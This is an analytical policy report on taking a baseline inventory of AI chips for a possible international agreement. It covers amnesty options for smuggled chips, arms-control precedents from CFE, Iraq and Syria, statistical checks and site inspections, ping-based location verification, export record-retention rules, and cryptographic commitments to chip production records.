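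If a firm had 2,000 smuggled H100s worth $50 million, and declaring them meant losing the chips and paying a $100 million fine, declaring would cost it $150 million. If it hid the chips and was caught, it would lose the same $150 million plus, say, another $100 million for the false declaration. Hiding them would then pay unless the chance of detection was above 60 per cent, which is very high for a small, portable stock.

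If a firm could declare its chips without losing them or paying a fine, it would have no direct reason to hide them, and even a small chance of detection would make honesty the better choice. This matters for counting China's chips because smuggled chips may make up about a third of its AI computing power.

The risk of exposing a supplier can also discourage other governments from cooperating. By January 1999, several governments had still not answered UN inspectors' questions meant to check what Iraq had bought abroad for its weapons programmes, according to UNSCOM (1999), the UN Special Commission that ran most of the inspections.

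### Amnesties and bulk entries

An amnesty could cover possession, the original purchase or only the act of declaring. Another option is to let holders file a bulk entry, which lists how many chips of each model they have but not where the chips came from.

| Option | What the inventory gains | Cost to export enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Full amnesty, with supplier and serial numbers | Entries that inspectors can match to sales | Holders escape punishment, but investigators learn who supplied them |
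| Promise not to use the declaration as evidence | The same, if holders trust the promise | Smaller, because prosecutors can still use evidence from elsewhere |
| Bulk entry without provenance | A total for each model | Investigators get almost no leads |
| Bulk entry with sealed serial numbers | A total now and a way to check it later | Investigators get leads only if the parties agree to open the list |

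If chips were declared only in bulk, nobody could tell whether a front company and the real holder in China had declared the same ones. If both submitted sealed lists of serial numbers, a neutral custodian could compare the lists and reveal only the number of duplicates. The authorities would still know from that number that someone had lied, so the front company would need protection too.

The promise not to use declarations as evidence is probably the best option for firms in countries that already prosecute smuggling. Several governments would have to make this promise, since an American one would not bind prosecutors in Singapore or Taiwan. Sealed bulk entries look more realistic for chip holders in China, because few of them would trust any promise from Washington.

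Any amnesty would weaken export controls somewhat, because buyers of smuggled chips might expect another one, and the chips would be worth more if their owners could eventually use them openly. Limiting the amnesty to chips acquired before a past date would reduce this problem. Excluding the people who organised the smuggling would preserve more of the deterrent, but chip holders might then stay silent to protect their suppliers.

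American officials will also object that an agreement rewards smuggling if it lets China keep every smuggled chip it declares, but making China give the chips up would give their holders a reason to hide them again. A compromise would be to let the chips stay in use at monitored sites without counting them towards China's future quota. The US government may find even that hard to accept while it is still prosecuting the people who supplied them.

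### Soviet equipment moved east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery and other major weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. On 18 November 1990, the day before 22 states signed it, delegates in Vienna exchanged books listing their forces. Doubts about the Soviet figures arose within days, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

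Negotiators could compare the Soviet Union's new declaration with figures it had given them in July 1988. Its tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the treaty area had fallen from about 142,000 to 64,000. American officials thought the new declaration, which included aircraft, was 20,000 to 40,000 items too low.

Soviet diplomats replied that much of the equipment had gone east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. They said the army had sent 8,000 tanks there, some of them to storage, and had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others. The Soviet foreign minister had described the transfers in a letter to the American secretary of state five weeks before the exchange.

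By January 1991, US intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, according to FAS. *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False*, a press report in the CIA's online archive, gives a revised figure of 17,000. It also reports that some weapons reached their new sites a month or so after the signing. American analysts didn't know where those weapons had come from, so they couldn't tell whether the move broke the treaty.

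A separate dispute concerned 6,289 items that had stayed in Europe but that the Soviet Union had transferred to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units it considered exempt. The treaty gave states 90 days to correct their data, but the Soviet update of 14 February 1991 still treated them as exempt. The United States refused to proceed with ratification until the Soviet Union gave way.

In June 1991, seven months after the exchange, the Soviet Union agreed to offset the tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in its naval and coastal units with equal cuts elsewhere. It also pledged to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Refusing to ratify worked because Moscow wanted the treaty. An early chip inventory without a treaty would offer less leverage.

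Chips would be much easier to move than tanks. If an agreement covered only some countries, firms could ship servers to a non-member before the cut-off date and then declare their remaining stock truthfully. They could also relabel an AI cluster as a military or telecommunications system. Declarations should therefore include recent transfers out of the agreement's area and any chips that a holder considers exempt. An early worldwide inventory would give investigators something to compare with later declarations, as the 1988 figures did.

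### Iraq's changing declarations

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, then destroy them under supervision. Its account of the biological programme changed repeatedly, as a chronology on the UN website records:

| Date | Iraq's position |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | It had no biological weapons programme |
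| August 1991 | It had done research for defensive purposes |
| July 1995 | It had run an offensive programme but had not put agents into weapons |
| August 1995 | It had also put agents into weapons |
| September 1997 | Its fifth full disclosure, which an expert panel unanimously found incomplete |

UNSCOM began to uncover the programme in 1994, when its inspectors compared the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for, much as an inventory team would compare chip production with declarations. The results strengthened their suspicion of a factory called Al Hakam. Further investigation led to the July 1995 admission, more than four years after the first declaration.

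Iraq disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, left for Jordan in August 1995. It handed over a large collection of documents at a farm near Baghdad. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years. The inspectors had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and had to revise the positive findings they had based on them.

Iraq disclosed its missiles sooner, declaring 53 in April 1991 and another 89 in March 1992. It said it had secretly destroyed most of the newly declared weapons the previous summer, in breach of the UN's terms. The secret destruction made even truthful statements hard to check, because inspectors had to count fragments and ask for destruction records that Iraq often claimed not to have. An owner who scraps chips without witnesses or paperwork would create the same problem.

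Claims that old equipment no longer matters also need checking. Iraq said that it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard agent and that the agent would have degraded long ago. Inspectors later found a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and the agent in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. Until 1996, Iraq also moved glass equipment for making chemical weapons around Baghdad in shipping containers. Servers would be easy to hide the same way.

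Iraq was already under a severe UN oil embargo, so getting caught in another lie may have seemed to add little to its punishment. Firms and states already under sanctions could reason the same way, so they need a credible promise of relief as well as a threat of further penalties.

In January 1999, nearly eight years after Iraq's first declaration, UNSCOM still couldn't verify the country's account of its weapons. However, searches after the 2003 invasion found only old chemical munitions and no active stockpile. If a holder couldn't account for some of its chips, that would likewise be a reason to investigate, but not proof that it still had them.

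### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its declared chemicals left the country for destruction in 2014. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, soon found gaps in the declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

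Pressure from other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) achieved little. In July 2020 they gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions, but Syria completed none of these measures. In April 2021 they suspended some of its rights in the organisation. By May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014.

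Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access and supplied documents, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief credited the government's cooperation for the discovery, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

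Syria then added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical to its declaration, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). The foreign minister said Syria made the correction in June 2026, more than 12 years after it joined the convention. Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026) also quotes the minister as saying that members unanimously restored Syria's rights on 9 July.

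An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* argues that Syria's new government cooperates because it wants sanctions relief and normal relations, not because outside enforcement worked. The new leaders could also blame their predecessors for the false declaration. A chip agreement can't count on a change of government, but it could offer leniency to a company's new managers if they quickly correct their predecessors' declaration.

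### How open companies and governments are now

Companies publish some chip numbers voluntarily, usually when the figures will impress investors. The figures from Amazon, CoreWeave and Cambricon show that firms can count their chips and are sometimes willing to share the numbers, although Amazon and CoreWeave later gave less detail. These figures are weaker evidence that firms would complete a full declaration honestly, because none of them lists sites or serial numbers. But listed companies risk legal trouble if they mislead investors, so their published figures are a useful check on their confidential declarations.

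China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing power, but not which chips the country has, who owns them or how many were smuggled in. As far as the official statements show, China hasn't offered to exchange such details in its AI dialogue with the United States.

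## Checking a declaration against records and sites

Chips omitted from a declaration are harder to detect than invented ones, so it makes sense to check the records first and use the results to decide which sites to visit.

### Comparing declared and produced totals

The first check is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for stock = chips made − chips retired − chips declared

The remainder is small compared with the totals, so a modest error in a total can be larger than the remainder itself. If the errors have separate causes, they combine as follows:

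error in remainder = √(production error² + retirement error² + declaration error²)

Here is the calculation for an invented world with about 20 million chips, first with public estimates and then with the companies' own records:

| Millions of chips | Public estimates | Company records |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.0 ± 1.5 | 20.0 ± 0.1 |
| Retired | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Declared | 18.8 ± 0.05 | 18.8 ± 0.05 |
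| Unaccounted for | 0.8 ± 1.5 | 0.8 ± 0.15 |

With public estimates, the remainder could be anywhere from −0.7 million to 2.3 million chips, so inspectors couldn't tell whether holders had declared everything or left out more than 2 million. With company records, the range is 0.65 million to 0.95 million, so some chips are missing from the declarations.

If holders declare far more chips than production records show, some may have listed the same chips twice or invented some, or the production figure may be too low. Inspectors should compare the totals separately for each model, because a surplus of H100s could otherwise hide a shortage of B200s.

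For a single country, the same check must also add imports and subtract exports, and two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips. An inspector who relied on Malaysia's figure would look for those chips in Malaysia, although Chinese customs had recorded their arrival. Goods that travel through Singapore could, however, explain much of the gap. Because records can differ this much, the remainder for a single country is less reliable than the remainder for the world.

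### Matching serial numbers

Even a remainder of zero doesn't show that the declarations are true, since 100,000 invented chips would exactly offset 100,000 hidden ones. Comparing serial numbers on the vendor's, server maker's and holders' lists separates the two:

| Vendor's log | Server maker's list | Declarations | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Listed | One holder | Correct entry | Include it in the random sample |
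| Listed | Listed | No holder | Omitted, scrapped or misread chip | Ask the last known buyer |
| Listed | Listed | Two holders | Recent resale or a false claim | Ask both holders to show the chip |
| Listed | Missing | No holder | Unsold chip, or one sold outside a server | Check warehouses and other invoices |
| Missing | Missing | One holder | Typing error, invented chip or unknown supplier | Read the number from the chip |

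Suppose a vendor's log has 1 million serial numbers and holders declare 985,000, of which 960,000 appear in the log. Then 40,000 of the vendor's chips have no declared holder, and 25,000 declared chips have no known origin. Comparing only the totals would suggest that 15,000 chips were missing. If 20,000 of the 25,000 unknown numbers turn out to be typing errors for chips in the log, 20,000 chips are still missing and 5,000 may be invented.

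Warranty repairs will cause some innocent mismatches, because a replacement chip has a new number. The server maker's repair records should connect the old number to the new one. Matching numbers can't detect a fake that carries a real chip's number, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly did, so someone still has to examine the hardware.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors don't need to see every chip. If a share *f* of the entries is false, one randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independently chosen entries are all true is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so:

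chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1 per cent false entries and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of checks needed:

| Share of false entries | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the list barely matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Three hundred checks work about as well on 10 million chips as on 100,000. They would do slightly better on a list of only 1,000, with a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 false entries.

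A fixed number of false entries gets harder to find as the stock grows, which is a modest argument for taking the inventory early. Ten thousand invented chips are 1 per cent of a list of 1 million but only 0.1 per cent of a list of 10 million, so inspectors would need ten times as many checks to find one.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips from the whole list, so they should choose the serial numbers first and then go wherever those chips are supposed to be. Many of the chips will be at a few very large sites, which will save some travel. Visiting three sites and checking 100 chips at each would be cheaper, but it could easily miss false entries that are concentrated at a few sites. If all the false entries were at 1 per cent of the sites, three randomly chosen sites would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one of those sites.

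Convincing fakes also reduce the chance that inspectors will find a false entry. If inspectors recognise only half of the false entries they examine, they need about 600 checks to have the same chance of finding one as they would with 300 checks if they recognised them all.

One false entry shouldn't count as proof of cheating. If clerks made mistakes in 0.5 per cent of the entries on an honest list, checking 300 entries would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. Inspectors should ask for an explanation, then check a larger sample from the same holder to see whether the errors follow a pattern.

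Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips, if states let them in. The inspectors would also install security cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. With cameras in place, inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the whole baseline count when an agreement came into force, but few owners are likely to accept permanent cameras before then.

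### Why a perfect sample can miss hidden chips

Inspectors can partly test whether declarations are complete by sampling from the vendor's shipment log. Sampling the declared chips can't test this, because the sample would never include an undeclared chip. If holders omitted 1 per cent of the chips in the log from their declarations, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one omitted chip. The inspectors would ask the last known buyer of that chip to show it or prove what happened to it. Shavit's proposed directory of chip owners would have allowed this test for every new chip.

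For chips already sold, the test would miss any that the vendor left out of the log and any from makers that refused to open their records. Without SMIC's and Huawei's records, inspectors would have no list from which to sample most Chinese-made chips, and would have to look for places where those chips might be in use.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the chance of finding a site changes with its size. Chips give off a lot of heat, so the most distinctive visible feature of a data centre is its cooling equipment:

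| Size | Power | Typical cooling | How easily the site blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Similar equipment is on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | It fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

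A 10-megawatt site needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable from satellites if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

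A classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The facts about cooling equipment are better evidence that detection gets harder as sites get smaller, though they don't establish an exact limit either.

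Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure comes from a single piece of open research. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. They are also very uncertain about deliberate concealment. They think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

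The limit will also shift as chips improve, because a site's heat depends on the power it draws. B200s provide almost twice as much computing per megawatt as H100s, so a site just small enough to go undetected can do much more with B200s.

Electricity records are a useful second source because data centres draw steady power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A data centre drawing only 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding the site could prevent.

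Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace, and the pictures still show only the outside of a building. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment have to be close to it, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a whole country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies more on people to find hidden data centres. It recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a site and how loyal they are. This method is therefore also weaker for smaller sites, which have fewer employees.

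Unmatched production gives a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten put that limit at about a million of the 20.2 million H100e that Epoch AI counted. A cautious inspector should use the top of the error range rather than the central figure. In the earlier example with public estimates, the top of the range was 2.3 million chips and the central figure was 0.8 million.

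Inspectors learn more from the limit when they combine it with the search for sites. If they could be sure of finding every site above 10,000 H100e, anyone hiding a million H100e would need at least 100 smaller sites. Each site would need deliveries, power and probably some staff, and discovering one could expose others. Hiding 50,000 H100e would take only five sites, and inspectors would be much less likely to find any of them.

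### Checking a chip's location remotely

Some chips could help inspectors check where they are. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A delay of 30 milliseconds allows for a distance of up to 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Malaysia or southern China. A slow network could also cause that delay when the chip is close to the server, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

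Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this approach with other ways of finding exported chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results. The CSET study considered five methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
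- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, ping-based checks and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

It judged them on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to calculate what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks, which strongly supports using ping-based checks first if the model's assumptions are reasonable. But the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not results from real chips, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. Feldgoise also thinks ping-based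 checks have serious limitations and recommends adding physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Physical inspections would matter more for a baseline inventory than they do in CSET's comparison. Ping-based checks reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, and a baseline has to include both. Broken chips also can't respond to a ping, and a chip whose owner has disconnected it from outside networks looks the same as a missing one. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests using ping-based checks to find anomalies and following up with video or on-site inspections, but warns that AI could be used to fake a video feed.

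Ping-based checks depend on a secret key inside each chip, which proves that the reply came from that chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on the method.

Location checks would be more useful if officials had a list of the chips that should respond. Without one, they could check the chips that responded but wouldn't know how many hadn't. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining the checks with a central chip registry.

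### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad, but it had not become law by 5 December 2026. Lawmakers were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, along with other restrictions on chip sales to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) counted at least four chip-export bills with active support in November. The Act may be among the bills that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman endorsed on 3 December, but Political Wire did not name them.

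*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose the mechanism. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, company statements and ping-based checks among the options.

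Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. The objection is sound because a holder who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. A stocktake still needs a fixed cut-off date, but inspectors could announce that date and keep their choice of sites secret until they arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the proposal to the defence bill prevents proper debate.

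Another dispute is over whether the Act would let the government disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. An inventory requires reliable information about where a chip is, but not the ability to disable it.

Even if the committee's version passes, it would do more to track later movements than to establish a baseline. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in American data centres, and it appears to leave out chips that are already abroad and don't change hands. The option of on-site audits or stocktakes at foreign data centres would be the most useful for an inventory. If auditors recorded every serial number they saw, a later inspector could compare their lists with those data centres' declarations.

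## Keeping sale and ownership records for later use

Inspectors can compare a declaration only with records that still exist. If no government takes an inventory soon, firms could at least keep the invoices, shipping papers and production lists that a later inventory would need. The law often no longer requires firms to keep records of AI chips they shipped in 2020, and the same will be true of the first H100 records in late 2027.

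### When firms may destroy their records

Under *Part 762*, the record-keeping part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's US export rules, American exporters must keep contracts, correspondence, accounts and most other papers about an export for five years. The five years run from the export, the end of the transaction or the last onward movement the firm knows about, whichever is latest. If a firm exported servers to Malaysia in June 2020 and knows that the buyer sent them on to Thailand in March 2023, it must keep its records until March 2028. If it never heard about the second shipment, it could have destroyed the records in June 2025.

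A known transfer to someone else in the same country now restarts the record-retention period too. It didn't under the 2021 edition of *Part 762*, which was in force when Nvidia was selling its early A100s.

Import records have a similar limit. According to the eCFR's *Record retention period*, US importers must keep most records for five years from the date of entry, but packing lists for only 60 days after customs finishes releasing the goods. A packing list may be the only shipping document that gives serial numbers. Singapore's rule is better for this purpose because it requires traders and their agents to keep packing lists, along with other trade documents, for at least five years from the approval of a permit, according to Singapore Customs' *Retaining Your Trade Documents*.

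According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU also requires exporters of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, to keep records for five years. The regulation's text, which Lexaris reproduces, counts the five years from the end of the calendar year and sets a three-year period for movements between member states. Before September 2021, the period for exports was also three years.

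Here is when firms could first destroy their records of two shipments, if nothing restarted the clock:

| Record | Clock starts | A100s shipped in June 2020 | H100s shipped in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export | Export | June 2025 | October 2027 |
| US import | Entry | June 2025 | October 2027 |
| Singapore trade documents | Permit approval | June 2025 | October 2027 |
| EU export of dual-use goods | End of the year | End of 2023 | End of 2027 |
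| Movement within the EU | End of the year | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |

An inventory team shouldn't assume that Taiwan, Malaysia and China also require records to be kept for five years. Taiwan's rules matter most because the best production records are there. Taiwan has its own *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), and a team should check how long they require each kind of record to be kept before relying on that record.

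These are minimum periods, and many firms probably keep their records longer. The first records lost would cover fairly little computing power, because A100s are slow by current standards and most of the stock is much newer. Records of chips sold in 2025 should survive until at least 2030 where US export rules apply. The deadline still matters, but it is less urgent than the A100 dates suggest.

### What the rules leave out

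Keeping every required record would still leave large gaps. The export rules don't cover domestic sales. If an owner moves chips from Texas to Virginia, no sale or export takes place, so these rules require no record of the move. Moving them to Ireland would count as an export even if the owner stayed the same.

Resales abroad are a bigger problem. The original exporter has to keep records only of the later movements it knows about, and a buyer that smuggles chips has good reason to hide them from the exporter. The rules can bind firms outside the United States, but American officials would struggle to enforce them against a shell company that has closed. Owners generally don't have to keep a record of the chips they scrap.

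The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters of firearms to keep records of each weapon's serial number, make, model and calibre, but it has no equivalent requirement for chips. An exporter that already has a list of chip serial numbers probably has to keep it as part of the transaction's records, but one that never made a list doesn't break any record-keeping rule. The firearms rule is a useful model for wording a chip rule, though it doesn't show how often serial numbers help investigators trace a gun.

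An older rule for some exports to Libya comes even closer to what a chip inventory needs. Firms with a particular US Treasury licence must record where in Libya the goods will be, who else may get temporary access to them, and when the user consumes, destroys or re-exports them. For AI chips, those fields would cover where the chips are, which tenants use them and when they are scrapped. The Libya rule applies to very few goods, so extending it to millions of chips would be much more work, but BIS wouldn't have to invent the fields.

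### Stopping the clock

BIS may be able to protect many old records by asking for them. Once any US government agency makes a formal or informal request for a record, the holder may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. The Commerce Department's May 2025 request for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records probably protected those records. BIS could send a similar request to Nvidia, AMD and the server makers for their export records of every AI chip model since the A100.

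The rule refers to requests for "a certain record or records", so a company could argue that such a broad letter exceeds what the rule allows. The letter also wouldn't cover domestic sales or restore records a firm had already destroyed. But it needs no new law, which makes it the best first step.

A longer retention period would protect records without a separate request. In February 2026 the head of export enforcement at BIS asked Congress to give the government ten years, up from five, to bring export-control cases, according to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026) would make this change. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 in April, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *S. 5380* (2026), introduced in August, has the same aim.

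The House bill doesn't change how long firms must keep records, but a longer requirement could follow, as it did for economic sanctions. Congress extended the time limit for bringing sanctions cases to ten years in April 2024, and the Treasury extended its record-keeping rule to match in March 2025 (LexBlog, *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement*, 2025).

If Congress passed the export bill in January 2027 and BIS took the same 11 months as the Treasury, the new retention rule would arrive in December 2027, two months after exporters could start destroying their first H100 records. BIS could avoid this gap by extending its own rule first or by sending a preservation request in the meantime.

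Requiring longer retention is harder for import records. The customs law in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Recordkeeping* (2019) bars the government from requiring anyone to keep most of these records for more than five years, so Congress would have to change the law.

### Reporting transfers and depositing copies

A duty to report transfers would create new records, while longer retention only preserves those that firms already make. CNAS argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or changes the ownership of a controlled AI chip. The government would then have its own copy of each report, even if the seller closed or deleted its files.

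The United States already requires American organisations to report transfers of some military goods. But Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves, the kind of sale most often missing from records. Reporting would also reveal little about past sales unless the first report had to list a chip's earlier owners.

Past records could go to a trusted archive instead. Each firm would deposit an encrypted copy of its shipment list and split the key into five parts, any three of which would open the file. The firm, two governments and two auditors would each hold one part. No single government could then open the list, and it could still be opened if one or two parts were lost. However, the holders would have to keep their parts safe for years, and two of them could join with the firm to open the file early.

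### How a cryptographic commitment works

A firm can also make its records hard to alter undetected, without handing them to anyone. It computes a short code from the whole list and publishes only the code. If anyone later changes the list, it will no longer match the published code.

This toy version uses four chips. It combines two codes by multiplying the first by three, adding the second and keeping the last two digits.

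1. The firm turns the record of each chip into a code. Chips A, B, C and D get 41, 76, 18 and 53.
2. It combines A and B: 3 × 41 + 76 = 199, which gives 99.
3. It combines C and D: 3 × 18 + 53 = 107, which gives 07.
4. It combines the two results: 3 × 99 + 7 = 304, which gives 04. The firm publishes 04.

Suppose an employee alters chip C's record, changing its code to 19. The second pair then gives 3 × 19 + 53 = 110, or 10, and the final code becomes 3 × 99 + 10 = 307, or 07. Anyone who compares 07 with the published 04 can tell that something has changed.

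The firm can also prove that chip C was on the list without showing the records of the other three chips. It gives an inspector C's record, D's code (53) and the combined code for A and B (99). The inspector repeats steps 3 and 4 and gets 04. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. For a list of 1 million chips, the inspector would need only about 20 codes from the firm.

With two-digit codes, about one altered record in 100 would keep its old code by chance. Real codes are so long that finding a second record with the same code is impractical. The firm should also add a secret random number to each record before coding it. Otherwise an inspector who received D's code could try likely chip numbers until one produced it.

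### The proposal for TSMC

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish such a code for its production records, and a new one whenever it adds a batch of chips. During testing, chipmakers commonly burn into each die a number that identifies its wafer and its position on the wafer. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. The number is far more reliable than a sticker because, although someone could damage it electrically, changing it to a chosen one would mean opening the package and rebuilding tiny circuits.

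Cankaya wants TSMC to act before any dispute begins. Once a lot is at stake, a rival could claim that someone had pressured TSMC or broken into its database, and a code from before the dispute would answer any claim of later tampering. The essay also cites alleged theft at TSMC. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former employees, and investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of confidential images. This is only weak evidence that insiders could alter production records, since photographing a screen is much easier than editing a database unnoticed. Still, the precaution is cheap enough to justify without strong evidence of tampering.

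US rules already require exporters that replace original papers with digital copies to use a system that logs every change and keeps the version first recorded unaltered. But the exporter runs that system itself. A published code would let outsiders check the records.

The code would establish that the list existed when TSMC published the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list was true or complete. If TSMC had left out 5,000 chips, or someone had edited the database the week before, the code would still match the false list. Cankaya considers a false original far-fetched, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and keep TSMC's staff quiet. That argument is persuasive for secret production but not for ordinary errors or false customers. TSMC made Ascend dies for a customer that was secretly buying for Huawei,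 and the code would have matched a list with the wrong name on it.

Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC has the full list, but TSMC would have to confirm this. The numbers identify dies, so a B200 would have two, and some numbered dies would have failed before they became chips. Connecting the dies to finished products would require TSMC's packaging records, and connecting those products to buyers would require records from Nvidia and the server makers. Each of these companies could publish its own code. Cankaya also cites a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each firm that handles a chip signs its number when passing it along. That would create a chain of custody for new chips, but firms could not sign retroactively for existing ones.

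### Costs and risks

| Option | Protects records of past sales | Records later resales | Makes tampering visible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Yes, if they still exist | No | No | Firms may challenge a broad request |
| Ten-year retention | Yes, if they still exist | Only those the firm knows about | No | The firm keeps the only copy |
| Transfer reports | Mostly no | Yes, if firms comply | Partly, through a second copy | Allies may object |
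| Trusted archive | Yes | Only if firms keep adding to it | Yes, by comparing copies | Thieves would have a single target |
| Commitment | No, it protects only against changes | Only if firms keep adding to it | Yes | Useless if the firm loses the list |

Commitments are the cheapest of these to run because an ordinary computer can quickly produce codes for millions of records. Most of the cost would be staff time to choose which records to include and store them with their random numbers. The published code doesn't reveal customers or quantities. If TSMC published a new code after every batch, competitors might learn something about its production schedule, but publishing monthly would prevent that.

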